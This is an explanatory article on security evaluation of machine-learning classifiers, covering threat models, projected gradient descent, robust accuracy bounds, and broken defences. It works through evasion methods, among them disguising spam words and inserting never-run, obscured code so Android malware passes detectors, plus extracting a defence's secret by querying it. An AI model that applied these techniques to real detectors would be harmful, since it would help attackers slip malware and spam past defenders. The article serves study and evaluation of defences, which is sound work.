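# Security evaluation of machine-learning classifiers: method, common errors and software tools

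## What a security evaluation measures

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph to "cat" or "truck". A machine-learning classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. In a security evaluation, an evaluator attacks the classifier to estimate how badly a capable adversary could make it fail. The result is usually a number or a curve, such as the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter every pixel slightly. Although this share looks like ordinary test accuracy, it comes from a search for failures. The search can miss some, so the true share may be lower.

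### Why held-out accuracy says little

Developers normally estimate accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. In k-fold cross-validation, they split the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Because all the parts come from the same pool, the average accuracy predicts performance in use only if future inputs follow the same distribution as that pool. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an intelligent adversary breaks it by choosing inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For example, a spam filter that classified 99 of the last 100 emails correctly may misclassify every email from a spammer who has worked out which words make the filter classify an email as legitimate.

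An early experiment showed that held-out error cannot replace a measurement under attack. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained six models on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and then searched for the smallest alterations that would make each model wrong on every training image. A network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64% and failed completely under an average alteration of 0.058, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. A heavily constrained linear classifier had a test error of 20%, but making it fail completely took an average alteration of 0.14, more than twice as large. Six models on one easy dataset do not establish a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

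Testing a classifier on data with random noise added does not show how it will perform against an adversary, who has no reason to sample at random. In the same experiment, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused the two-layer network no errors, although the noise was larger than the alteration that had ruined the network's accuracy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

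### Evasion, poisoning and the size of a change

In an evasion attack, the adversary changes an input at test time so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes the training data so that a classifier trained on it fails later. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, mentions attackers who sent spam full of words typical of legitimate mail. The spam filter trained on these messages and afterwards blocked legitimate mail. Poisoning also corrupts any cross-validation run on the altered data. The definitions below are for evasion.

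Most modern attacks use the model's logits and gradients. The logits are the model's raw scores, one per class, before conversion into probabilities. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. The gradient here is a list with one entry per input feature (per pixel, for example), giving how fast a score changes as that feature changes. Training uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. The attack tries to reduce the attack loss, a function that is low when the model is wrong. A common choice is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

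An attacker who may change anything can simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and a classifier that then answers "truck" has made no mistake. So the threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, normally includes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, and a distance in which to measure it:

- l0 counts the features that changed, however much each one moved.
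- l1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any single feature.

The choice of norm shapes the attack. Biggio and Roli describe l2 and l-infinity attacks on images as spreading a faint blur over all the pixels, and l1 attacks as strongly altering a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, an l-infinity budget below 1 would allow no changes, so l0 is the more natural measure. Every such budget rests on the assumption that a change of this size leaves the true class unchanged.

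### Two definitions of robustness

Write f for the classifier, x for an input whose true class is y, x′ for the altered input and D for the distance. Carlini and colleagues set out two definitions in common use. One is the worst-case loss within a budget:

mean over inputs of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

L here is an ordinary classification loss, high when the classifier is wrong, so its sign is opposite to that of the attack loss. Let L be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the formula gives the error rate under the best possible attack. Subtract it from 1 and the result is robust accuracy. The other definition drops the budget and takes the mean smallest successful change:

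mean over inputs of [ min D(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y ]

Evaluators use fixed-budget attacks to estimate the worst-case loss for changes of size up to ε. To estimate the smallest change that causes an error, they use minimum-norm attacks, which have no fixed size limit.

The mean smallest change and the robust accuracy at a fixed budget can rank classifiers in opposite order. Suppose the smallest changes that cause an error on four inputs are 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25 for classifier A, and 0.10 on each input for classifier B. A has the better mean, 0.13 against 0.10, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can cause errors on half of A's inputs and none of B's. Biggio and Roli object to minimally changed examples as a security measure for similar reasons. They argue that such examples support a guarantee only against an average level of change, and that a real attacker would rather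 be misclassified with high confidence than narrowly. This is a fair objection to the mean, but it applies less to the individual distances, because the share of inputs whose smallest change exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at ε, for every ε.

### Projected gradient descent, with a worked example

The standard way to search within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, writing it as an ascent on the classification loss. Written as a descent on the attack loss ℓ, the l-infinity version is

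x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) − α · sign(∇ℓ(x(t))) ]

The attack starts at the original input or at a random point near it. At each iteration, it computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the step size α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then returns the point to the allowed region by clipping any feature that is more than ε from its original value or outside its valid range. For an l2 budget, the attack uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its signs. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

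A linear classifier with two features can be attacked by hand. Suppose the weights are (3, −1), the bias is −0.5, and a positive score means class "positive". The input (0.4, 0.5) belongs to that class and gets the score 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier is right. The attacker uses the score as the loss. Its gradient equals the weights at every point, so she lowers the score by decreasing the first feature and increasing the second. If an l-infinity limit lets her change each feature by at most 0.1, she can reach (0.3, 0.6). This lowers the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4, to −0.2, and the classifier assigns the input to the wrong class.

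She did not need the whole budget. Since each unit of l-infinity change is worth 4 points of score, a change of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 already reaches the boundary, and anything beyond it is an error. The other distances give other answers for the same input:

| Distance | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 1 feature | (0.333, 0.5) |
| l1 | 0.067 | (0.333, 0.5) |
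| l2 | 0.063 | (0.34, 0.52) |
| l-infinity | 0.05 | (0.35, 0.55) |

Under an l1 limit, the strongest attack on a linear classifier puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight. Under an l-infinity limit, every feature can change by the full amount regardless of the others, so the strongest attack changes them all. This is why l-infinity attacks grow stronger as inputs have more features, and why random noise is a poor substitute for them. For example, if a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights all of size 1, changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the score by 78.4. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 2.8.

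In the two-feature example, PGD with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04 moves the input to (0.36, 0.54) after one step, where the score is 0.04. After two steps the input is (0.32, 0.58) and the score is −0.12, so the classifier gets it wrong. The third step would take the input to (0.28, 0.62), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to (0.3, 0.6). An evaluator who stopped after one step would have seen a positive score and recorded this input as robust.

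### Why a failed attack proves so little

That slip, on a larger scale, is the central problem of security evaluation. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on a given input, since anyone can check that the altered input is within the budget and is misclassified. When an attack fails, however, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) state in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one way of bypassing a defence is enough to show that it can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

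Evaluators usually cannot compute the maximum in the definition of worst-case loss for a deep network, so they use the highest-loss point their attack found. An attack may miss some inputs that can be broken, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure for the inputs tested. A better attack can lower it. Adding another attack, and counting an input as broken if either one breaks it, can lower it but cannot raise it. A measured smallest change is likewise an upper bound on the true smallest change.

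The bound fell as stronger attacks were tried on one well-known defence. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. When the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Three years later, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and reported 44.04% accuracy for a network trained with the same defence. An evaluation that stopped at FGSM would have overstated the defence's robustness by about 12 percentage points.

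Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think 45.8% was close to the lowest accuracy an attack could reach. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up rather well for their own defence, but it doesn't show that PGD is reliable against others. Croce and Hein also tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 66.9%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93%.

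Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy: the share of test inputs for which the evaluator can prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The proof is simple for the linear classifier above. An l-infinity change of 0.04 lowers the score by at most 0.16, so a score of 0.2 stays positive. Proofs are much harder for deep networks. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that verifying even a modestly sized network was often computationally intractable, and that the proofs cover only the specific inputs examined. Where both upper and lower bounds are available, they can confine the true robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network with a verified lower bound of 93.32%, on which AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. For CIFAR-10 with large budgets, however, they considered provable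 defences, as of 2020, not yet competitive with the measured robustness of adversarial training.

### From spam filters to broken defences

Attacks on classifiers began before deep networks made them famous. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter while leaving it readable. The attacker altered the words with the largest weights, as in the worked example. Many then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, attacked it as aggressively as they could, and evaded it with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this low rate to the classifier's nonlinearity, but the actual reason was that their attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this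 one.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent to attack PDF malware detectors that count keywords. Their attacker could only add keywords, since removing content tends to corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because the network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary and the descent stalled after a few steps. The attack succeeded far more often once it included a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files. An evaluation that stopped at the first result would have wrongly reported that the network was secure.

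Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon independently in 2013, out of curiosity about what image networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen class, found that barely visible changes were enough, and called the altered images adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns* credits this work with the surge of interest that followed, which brought many proposed defences.

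Many defences against adversarial examples were later broken. A prominent early one was defensive distillation, a retraining method. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation stopped existing attacks by inflating the logits. They scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and made the model assign a wrong class of their choice to 96.4% of MNIST images. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

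By 2020 nearly every defence paper included adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used well-known techniques to circumvent thirteen defences that had been evaluated with such attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail. The same year, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. Like the original figures, these lower ones were upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a program that assembles an attack to suit each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested,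 it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack had.

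## Stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robust accuracy of 45% is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker wanted, what she knew about the classifier and what she could change. Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed a framework, first printed in 2014, for writing these assumptions down. It treats the attacker as rational. Once the evaluator has specified the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, the best attack is the solution to an optimisation problem, and the evaluator can simulate it before the classifier is deployed.

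### The goal

The evaluator first states what kind of harm the attacker wants to cause. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets something malicious, such as a spam email, past the classifier. In an availability violation, the attacker makes the classifier useless to legitimate users, for example by causing it to block their mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information, such as a user's stored fingerprint. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, keeps these three categories but also counts attacks on a model's energy use and response time as availability attacks.

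The evaluator also states whether the attack is targeted (aimed at one or a few particular samples) or indiscriminate (any sample will do). The evaluator then expresses the goal as a quantity for the attacker to maximise. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, this could be the share of malicious samples that the classifier accepts as legitimate.

"Targeted" has two meanings. Carlini and colleagues use it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. Biggio and Roli call that property error specificity and use "targeted" for attacks on particular victims. An attack that makes a classifier label any photograph of a cat "truck" is therefore targeted by Carlini and colleagues' definition but indiscriminate by Biggio and Roli's. Error specificity does not apply to a spam filter, which has only one wrong answer for each email.

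### Knowledge, capability and strategy

The framework lists five items under knowledge, four under capability and three under strategy. The last column of the table below shows each item for the spam filter that Biggio, Fumera and Roli use as their first example.

| | What the evaluator states | Spam example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The training data | Irrelevant, since she knows the trained filter |
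| | The feature set | Known: the words that the filter looks for |
| | The learning algorithm and kind of decision function | Known: linear |
| | The trained parameters | Known: every weight and the threshold |
| | Feedback from the classifier, such as answers to queries | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| Capability | Whether she can influence the training data or only the test data | Test data only |
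| | Whether she can change the proportions of the classes, and how far | No |
| | Which samples she controls in each class, and how many | Every spam email, no legitimate ones |
| | Which features she can change, how far, and under what constraints | Any word, up to a maximum number per email |
| Strategy | How the class proportions change | They stay the same |
| | What fraction of each class she alters | All the spam, none of the legitimate mail |
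| | How she alters the features | She makes the changes that lower the spam score most |

The constraints on what an attacker can change depend on the application. An attacker who edits malware, for example, has to keep it working, and some features are correlated, so she cannot change one without changing another.

The five items of knowledge are more exact than the labels "white-box" and "black-box", and much more exact than "grey-box", which covers everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" both for an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters and for one who knows the parameters but not the training data. An attacker with the parameters can compute gradients directly, but one with only the architecture must first train a substitute model. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024), a survey of attacker knowledge, finds that earlier surveys hardly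 went beyond white-box and black-box. Its own account includes the attacker's computing resources and the code used to train the model, which the 2014 framework does not list separately.

Even a black-box attacker knows something about the classifier. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does when it runs. Inserting code that never runs will not affect such a detector, so the attacker must know, or find out, what kind of features it uses.

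The capability items are incomplete too, because they cover only data. Vassilev and colleagues also list attackers who can change a model's parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm.

### From assumptions to training and test sets

The evaluator turns a completed list into a measurement in four steps:

1. **Attack scenario.** State the goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the strategy.
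2. **Data model.** For the training data and the test data separately, state the proportion of each class, the probability that the attacker has altered a sample of that class, and the distributions of altered and unaltered samples.
3. **Construction of the sets.** Draw training and test sets that follow this model.
4. **Performance evaluation.** Train the classifier on the training set and measure it on the test set in the usual way.

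The data model treats each class as a mixture:

p(x | y) = p(x | y, altered) · p(altered | y) + p(x | y, unaltered) · p(unaltered | y)

Here x is a sample and y is its class. The model still assumes stationarity for unaltered samples, so the evaluator can draw them from data already collected. Often no formula describes the altered samples, so the evaluator runs the attack on real samples and draws from the results.

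To add one email to a test set, the evaluator picks a class at random in the stated proportions, determines at random whether the attacker has altered the email, and takes one from the matching pool. Suppose 60% of emails are spam and the attacker controls half of the spam. Each draw then has a 40% chance of producing a legitimate email, a 30% chance of ordinary spam and a 30% chance of altered spam. If the evaluator has several pairs of training and test sets from cross-validation, she repeats the procedure for each pair and averages the results.

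In the special case of an evasion test where the attacker alters every test image, the evaluator can replace each image with its altered version. The full data model is more useful when the attacker controls only some of the samples or adds her own to the training set, as in the paper's intrusion-detection example.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a second account of the framework, adds the step of repeating the evaluation with other levels of knowledge or capability, or with a different scenario. Results from one scenario are little guide to the others, since a filter that withstands an attacker who doesn't know its weights may fail against one who does.

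An evaluator can fill in the rest of the table correctly and still choose a weak attack for the last row, because none of these steps involves checking how good the simulated attack is. Biggio, Fumera and Roli acknowledge that their method gives only high-level guidelines for simulating attacks, and that its results depend on the data used.

### A spam filter attacked by hand

The spam filter in the first example is simple enough for the evaluator to find the best attack exactly. The filter checks which words from its list occur in an email, adds up their weights and a bias, and accepts the email as legitimate if the total is below zero. The attacker can disguise a word that suggests spam, for example by writing "pr1ze", or insert a word that is typical of legitimate mail. Each edit counts as one change.

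Suppose an email contains "prize", with a weight of +2.0, and "free", with a weight of +1.2. It does not contain "meeting" (−1.5) or "attached" (−0.8), and the bias is −0.5. The score is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, so the filter blocks the email. The attacker works through the words from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, disguising positive-weight words that the email contains and inserting negative-weight words that it lacks.

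| Changes so far | Latest change | Score | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.7 | Spam |
| 1 | Disguise "prize" | 0.7 | Spam |
| 2 | Insert "meeting" | −0.8 | Legitimate |
| 3 | Disguise "free" | −2.0 | Legitimate |
| 4 | Insert "attached" | −2.8 | Legitimate |

This choice of two words lowers the score more than any other, because each word contributes its weight independently of the rest. If an email still counts as spam after the attacker has made every change she is allowed, no attacker with the same powers could have got it past the filter.

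Small changes to the assumptions alter the result. If the attacker can insert words but not disguise them, her two insertions lower the score only to 0.4, and the filter still blocks her email. If she can do both but doesn't know the weights, she might use two changes on "free" and "attached". The score is then 0.7, which is also too high to pass the filter.

Her goal also matters. Two changes are enough if she only wants to cross the threshold. But Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that a defender can defeat an attack that barely succeeds by making the threshold slightly stricter. If the filter accepted only scores below −1, it would catch the email with two changes and miss the one with three. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker lowers the score as far as her allowance permits.

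The same chapter describes perfect knowledge as a way to compute a lower bound on a classifier's performance under attack. This is correct for the spam filter, where the attack is optimal and an attacker who knows less cannot do more damage, but not for a deep network, where even a fully informed attacker may fail to find the most damaging attack.

### Eight filters that looked alike

Biggio, Fumera and Roli used this attack to choose between real filters. Their data came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. They trained on the first 10,000 emails to arrive and tested on the next 10,000. They built eight models by training two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

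Lowering the score at which a filter blocks an email catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. Plotting the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked gives a curve. The measure is the area under this curve up to the point where the filter blocks 10% of legitimate mail, so its best possible value is 0.1. It leaves out settings that block more legitimate mail because blocking a legitimate email does more harm than letting a spam email through.

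Without an attack, the eight models performed very similarly, so a designer looking only at those results could have picked any of them. As the attacker changed more words per email, the measure fell at very different rates across the models, reaching zero at between 30 and 50 changed words. At that point the filter caught none of the spam, even when set to block a tenth of the legitimate mail.

Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength. It was as accurate as the others on unaltered mail, so the designer could gain security without losing accuracy. It probably did better because it spreads its evidence over more words, so each change removes less of it. In the small example above, by contrast, disguising one word removed 2.0 of the 2.7 points.

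The ranking comes from one collection of emails and one kind of attack, which changed the lists of words given to the filters without rewriting the emails themselves. The experiment identified the least fragile of eight filters, but a fully informed attacker could defeat all of them. Even the best failed completely by the time the attacker had changed 50 words.

### An attacker with little knowledge

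In the paper's second example, the attacker knows far less. A security system compares a person's face and fingerprint with the stored records of the user they claim to be, then combines the two matching scores to decide whether to accept the person. Many people believed such a system would be safer than either check alone, because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

The simulated impostor knows whom she is impersonating and which traits the system uses, but not how it combines their scores. She gets no feedback and can fake one trait. To simulate the fake trait, Biggio, Fumera and Roli used scores from 517 people and replaced one of the impostor's two scores with a score from a genuine user.

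When the system was set to accept 90% of genuine users, it normally accepted 0.1% of impostors. A faked face raised that rate to 10%, and a faked fingerprint raised it to about 70%. These figures assume a perfect copy of the trait, which the paper acknowledges may be too pessimistic. They still show that an attacker with little knowledge can be effective. The impostor did not need the system's parameters because her attack involved no optimisation.

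### Claims that an experiment can refute

The framework can describe any attacker, including one too weak to be worth testing. Carlini and colleagues narrow the choice in their 2019 guidelines. They treat the threat model as part of the defence, on the grounds that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, they argue, claims about a defence are often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace the whole image immediately refutes the claim "this classifier is robust", but nothing can refute it if the developers can dismiss each successful attack as one they never meant to stop.

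Anyone trying to break a defence must also respect its threat model. If a defence claims robustness to l2 changes of at most 1.5, Carlini and colleagues argue that an adversarial example with an l-infinity change below 0.1 does not break it unless the example also meets the l2 limit. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, for instance, gives an l2 change of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, nearly twice the limit. An attack that exceeds the limit would still be worth publishing, because it would show that the defence may be of limited use in practice. If a defence claims robustness under several distances, breaking one of those claims is enough to break the defence.

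Unstated assumptions about the attacker can greatly affect the result of an evaluation, as a recent case from outside classification shows. Some developers of language models try to stop competitors from training cheaper "student" models on their models' answers. One type of defence alters the answers so that students learn less from them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators of this type of defence had assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers exactly as received. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitive passages from the answers produced under one such defence before training, the students became significantly more accurate than the defence's original evaluation had reported. This attack required no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence worked.

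Libon and colleagues propose that every evaluation of these defences state how many calls the attacker can make, how many distinct questions she has, and what the interface lets her send and see. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that predict how their surroundings will change, also recommends stating the number of queries, along with what the attacker knows about the defence and the deployed version of the model. The version matters because developers may update a model after its evaluation.

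### What a defender may keep secret

Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military communication in the nineteenth century: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The principle also applies to black-box evaluations. The attacker may lack the model's weights, but Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that she will never learn which defence she faces. The NIST taxonomy likewise counts knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge.

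A classifier that is robust to an attacker with complete knowledge is also robust to one with less, but the reverse does not hold. Testing against an informed attacker therefore gives a result that doesn't depend on the design staying hidden. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out what she is dealing with. But an evaluation that relies on secrecy becomes worthless if the design leaks, and the evaluator can't measure how likely that is.

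Defenders may still keep secrets that meet two conditions, which Carlini and colleagues derive from cryptographers' practice of publishing their algorithms and hiding only the keys. A secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must be unable to extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet both conditions, provided the evaluation assumes that the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

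AI-Guardian, a defence presented at a leading security conference in 2023, depended on a secret that failed this test. The secret was a transformation that it applied to each input before classifying it. The developers argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to learn it. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the transformation by querying the defended model, which the defence's own threat model allowed. Robustness fell from the claimed 98% to 8%. The developers had not tried to extract the secret themselves. They also had not specified the set of possible secrets, so there was no mechanical way to generate a new one.

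*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) argues for a similar idea more carefully. It publishes the algorithm, hides only a key, and argues that the key meets both conditions. Both arguments have weaknesses. Replacing the key means retraining the model, which is much slower than changing a password. The threat model also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output for the correct key. An attacker with query access would use those outputs to search for the key, so the assumption excludes the case that the extraction condition is meant to cover.

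### The attacker who is unaware of the defence

A much weaker attacker does not know that there is a defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested detectors, which are add-ons that try to recognise adversarial examples, against three attackers. The "zero-knowledge" attacker attacks the original model without knowing that a detector is present. The "perfect-knowledge" attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool both it and the model. The "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for a black-box attacker who may send many queries and learn from the answers, so readers need to check how each paper defines the term.

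Two years later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that there was no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. In their view, withstanding such an attacker is a bare minimum and does not suggest that a defence will withstand any other. Carlini and Wagner had included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against her. They regretted not saying so explicitly and asked others to stop citing their paper to justify such tests.

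The spam filter shows why surviving this attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Suppose the filter's owner adds a check that blocks every email containing a disguised word such as "pr1ze". An attacker who doesn't know about the check keeps disguising words, and the filter catches all her emails, so the defence looks perfect in a test against her. An attacker who knows about the check writes "reward" instead. If that word is not on the filter's list, the score falls by the same 2.0 points and the check finds nothing. The defence has blocked only one way of lowering the score, and the email gets through as easily as before.

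Standard attacks with their default settings have the same weakness, even when the evaluator runs them on the complete defended model. Researchers developed and tuned them against earlier defences, so they may work poorly on a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work out what attack could defeat the particular defence, and then try it. They ask for this in every evaluation, including those that measure worst-case behaviour with no real attacker in mind.

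An attack can show that a defence can fail even if the attacker does not know which defence the victim uses. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested attacks on models that predict a number rather than a class. The attacker knew the training data, the features and the model, but not the defence. Her poisoned data got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one. If her attacks had failed, the defences would still have needed testing against an attacker who designs her data to get past them.

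## Whether the tested attacker resembles a real one

The attack on the eight spam filters changed lists of words, and nobody had to write an email that contained those words and still advertised a product. With images this hardly matters, because the features are the pixels, and an attacker can save the pixel values she wants as a picture. In most security applications, however, software converts an object, such as an app or a network connection, into the list of numbers that the classifier receives, and the attacker can change that list only by changing the object.

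In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of possible objects the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). A gradient attack produces a feature list x′ that fools the classifier, but the attacker then needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′. Such an object may not exist, or she may have no way to find it. For software, φ is usually neither invertible nor differentiable, so she cannot calculate which change to the code would produce x′.

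### One app, two wrong answers

Ignoring the object can make a classifier look either weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose a detector of malicious Android apps adds the weights of an app's features to a bias of −0.5 and blocks the app if the resulting score is above zero. A malicious app earns money by secretly texting premium-rate numbers. It has the features "sends text messages" (+2.0) and "reads contacts" (+1.0), so its score is 2.5. Six features typical of legitimate apps have negative weights: −0.6 for showing a map and −0.5 for each of the other five.

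| What the test allows | Best attack | Score | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two changes | Remove "sends text messages" and "reads contacts" | −0.5 | Accept |
| Two additions | Add the map and one other feature | 1.4 | Block |
| Any number of additions | Add all six features | −0.3 | Accept |

An evaluator who allows any two changes to the app will report that the detector fails. But the changed app can't send texts, so it is harmless and earns the attacker nothing. If the evaluator allows only two additions, the report will be that the detector withstands the attack, although a real attacker could add more, since adding code that never runs takes little effort.

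The weights of the six added features sum to −3.1, which should give a score of −0.6. The actual score is −0.3 because the map code needs the location permission, which has a weight of +0.3. With the map and four other features, the attacker would expect a score of −0.1, but the app would score 0.2 and the detector would block it.

### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an evaluator should state about any attack on real objects:

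- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this by a set of tests on which both versions must give the same results.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often takes human judges.
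- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives whatever cleaning happens before classification. One earlier attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. A defender can undo this by looking for permissions that the code never uses.

Researchers still judge attacks by this list. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, adopts all four as its criteria.

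Meeting the constraints usually changes features that the attacker did not mean to change, like the location permission. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wanted the change δ, her finished object has the features x + δ + η. They compare adding η to the projection step in PGD, except that the attacker generally can't work out η until she has built the object.

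They also prove two theorems about when an attack on features corresponds to an attack on objects. Ω denotes the limits that real objects place on feature changes, such as "additions only". An attack on the object can exist only if there is a successful attack on its features within Ω. The reverse also holds if the attacker can make, without side effects, every feature change that Ω allows. She can do this with the pixels of an image file, but generally not with a program.

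### Evasion with working Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that checks for about the same kinds of features as the example above, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The team trained and tested both detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious.

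The attacker in this experiment knows the detector completely. She takes the 500 features that count most strongly towards "legitimate" and copies pieces of working code with those features from legitimate apps. She inserts each piece into a nearly empty app to see which other features it brings. Then she adds pieces to her malware, starting with those that lower its score most, until the detector accepts the malware. She puts each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the added code never runs, and disguises the condition so that automatic analysis cannot easily detect this.

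The attack evaded both detectors with every malicious app they had originally caught, excluding apps on which the code-analysis tool crashed. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000. The evidence that the malware still worked is somewhat weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each app on an emulator, but otherwise relied on having added only code that doesn't run.

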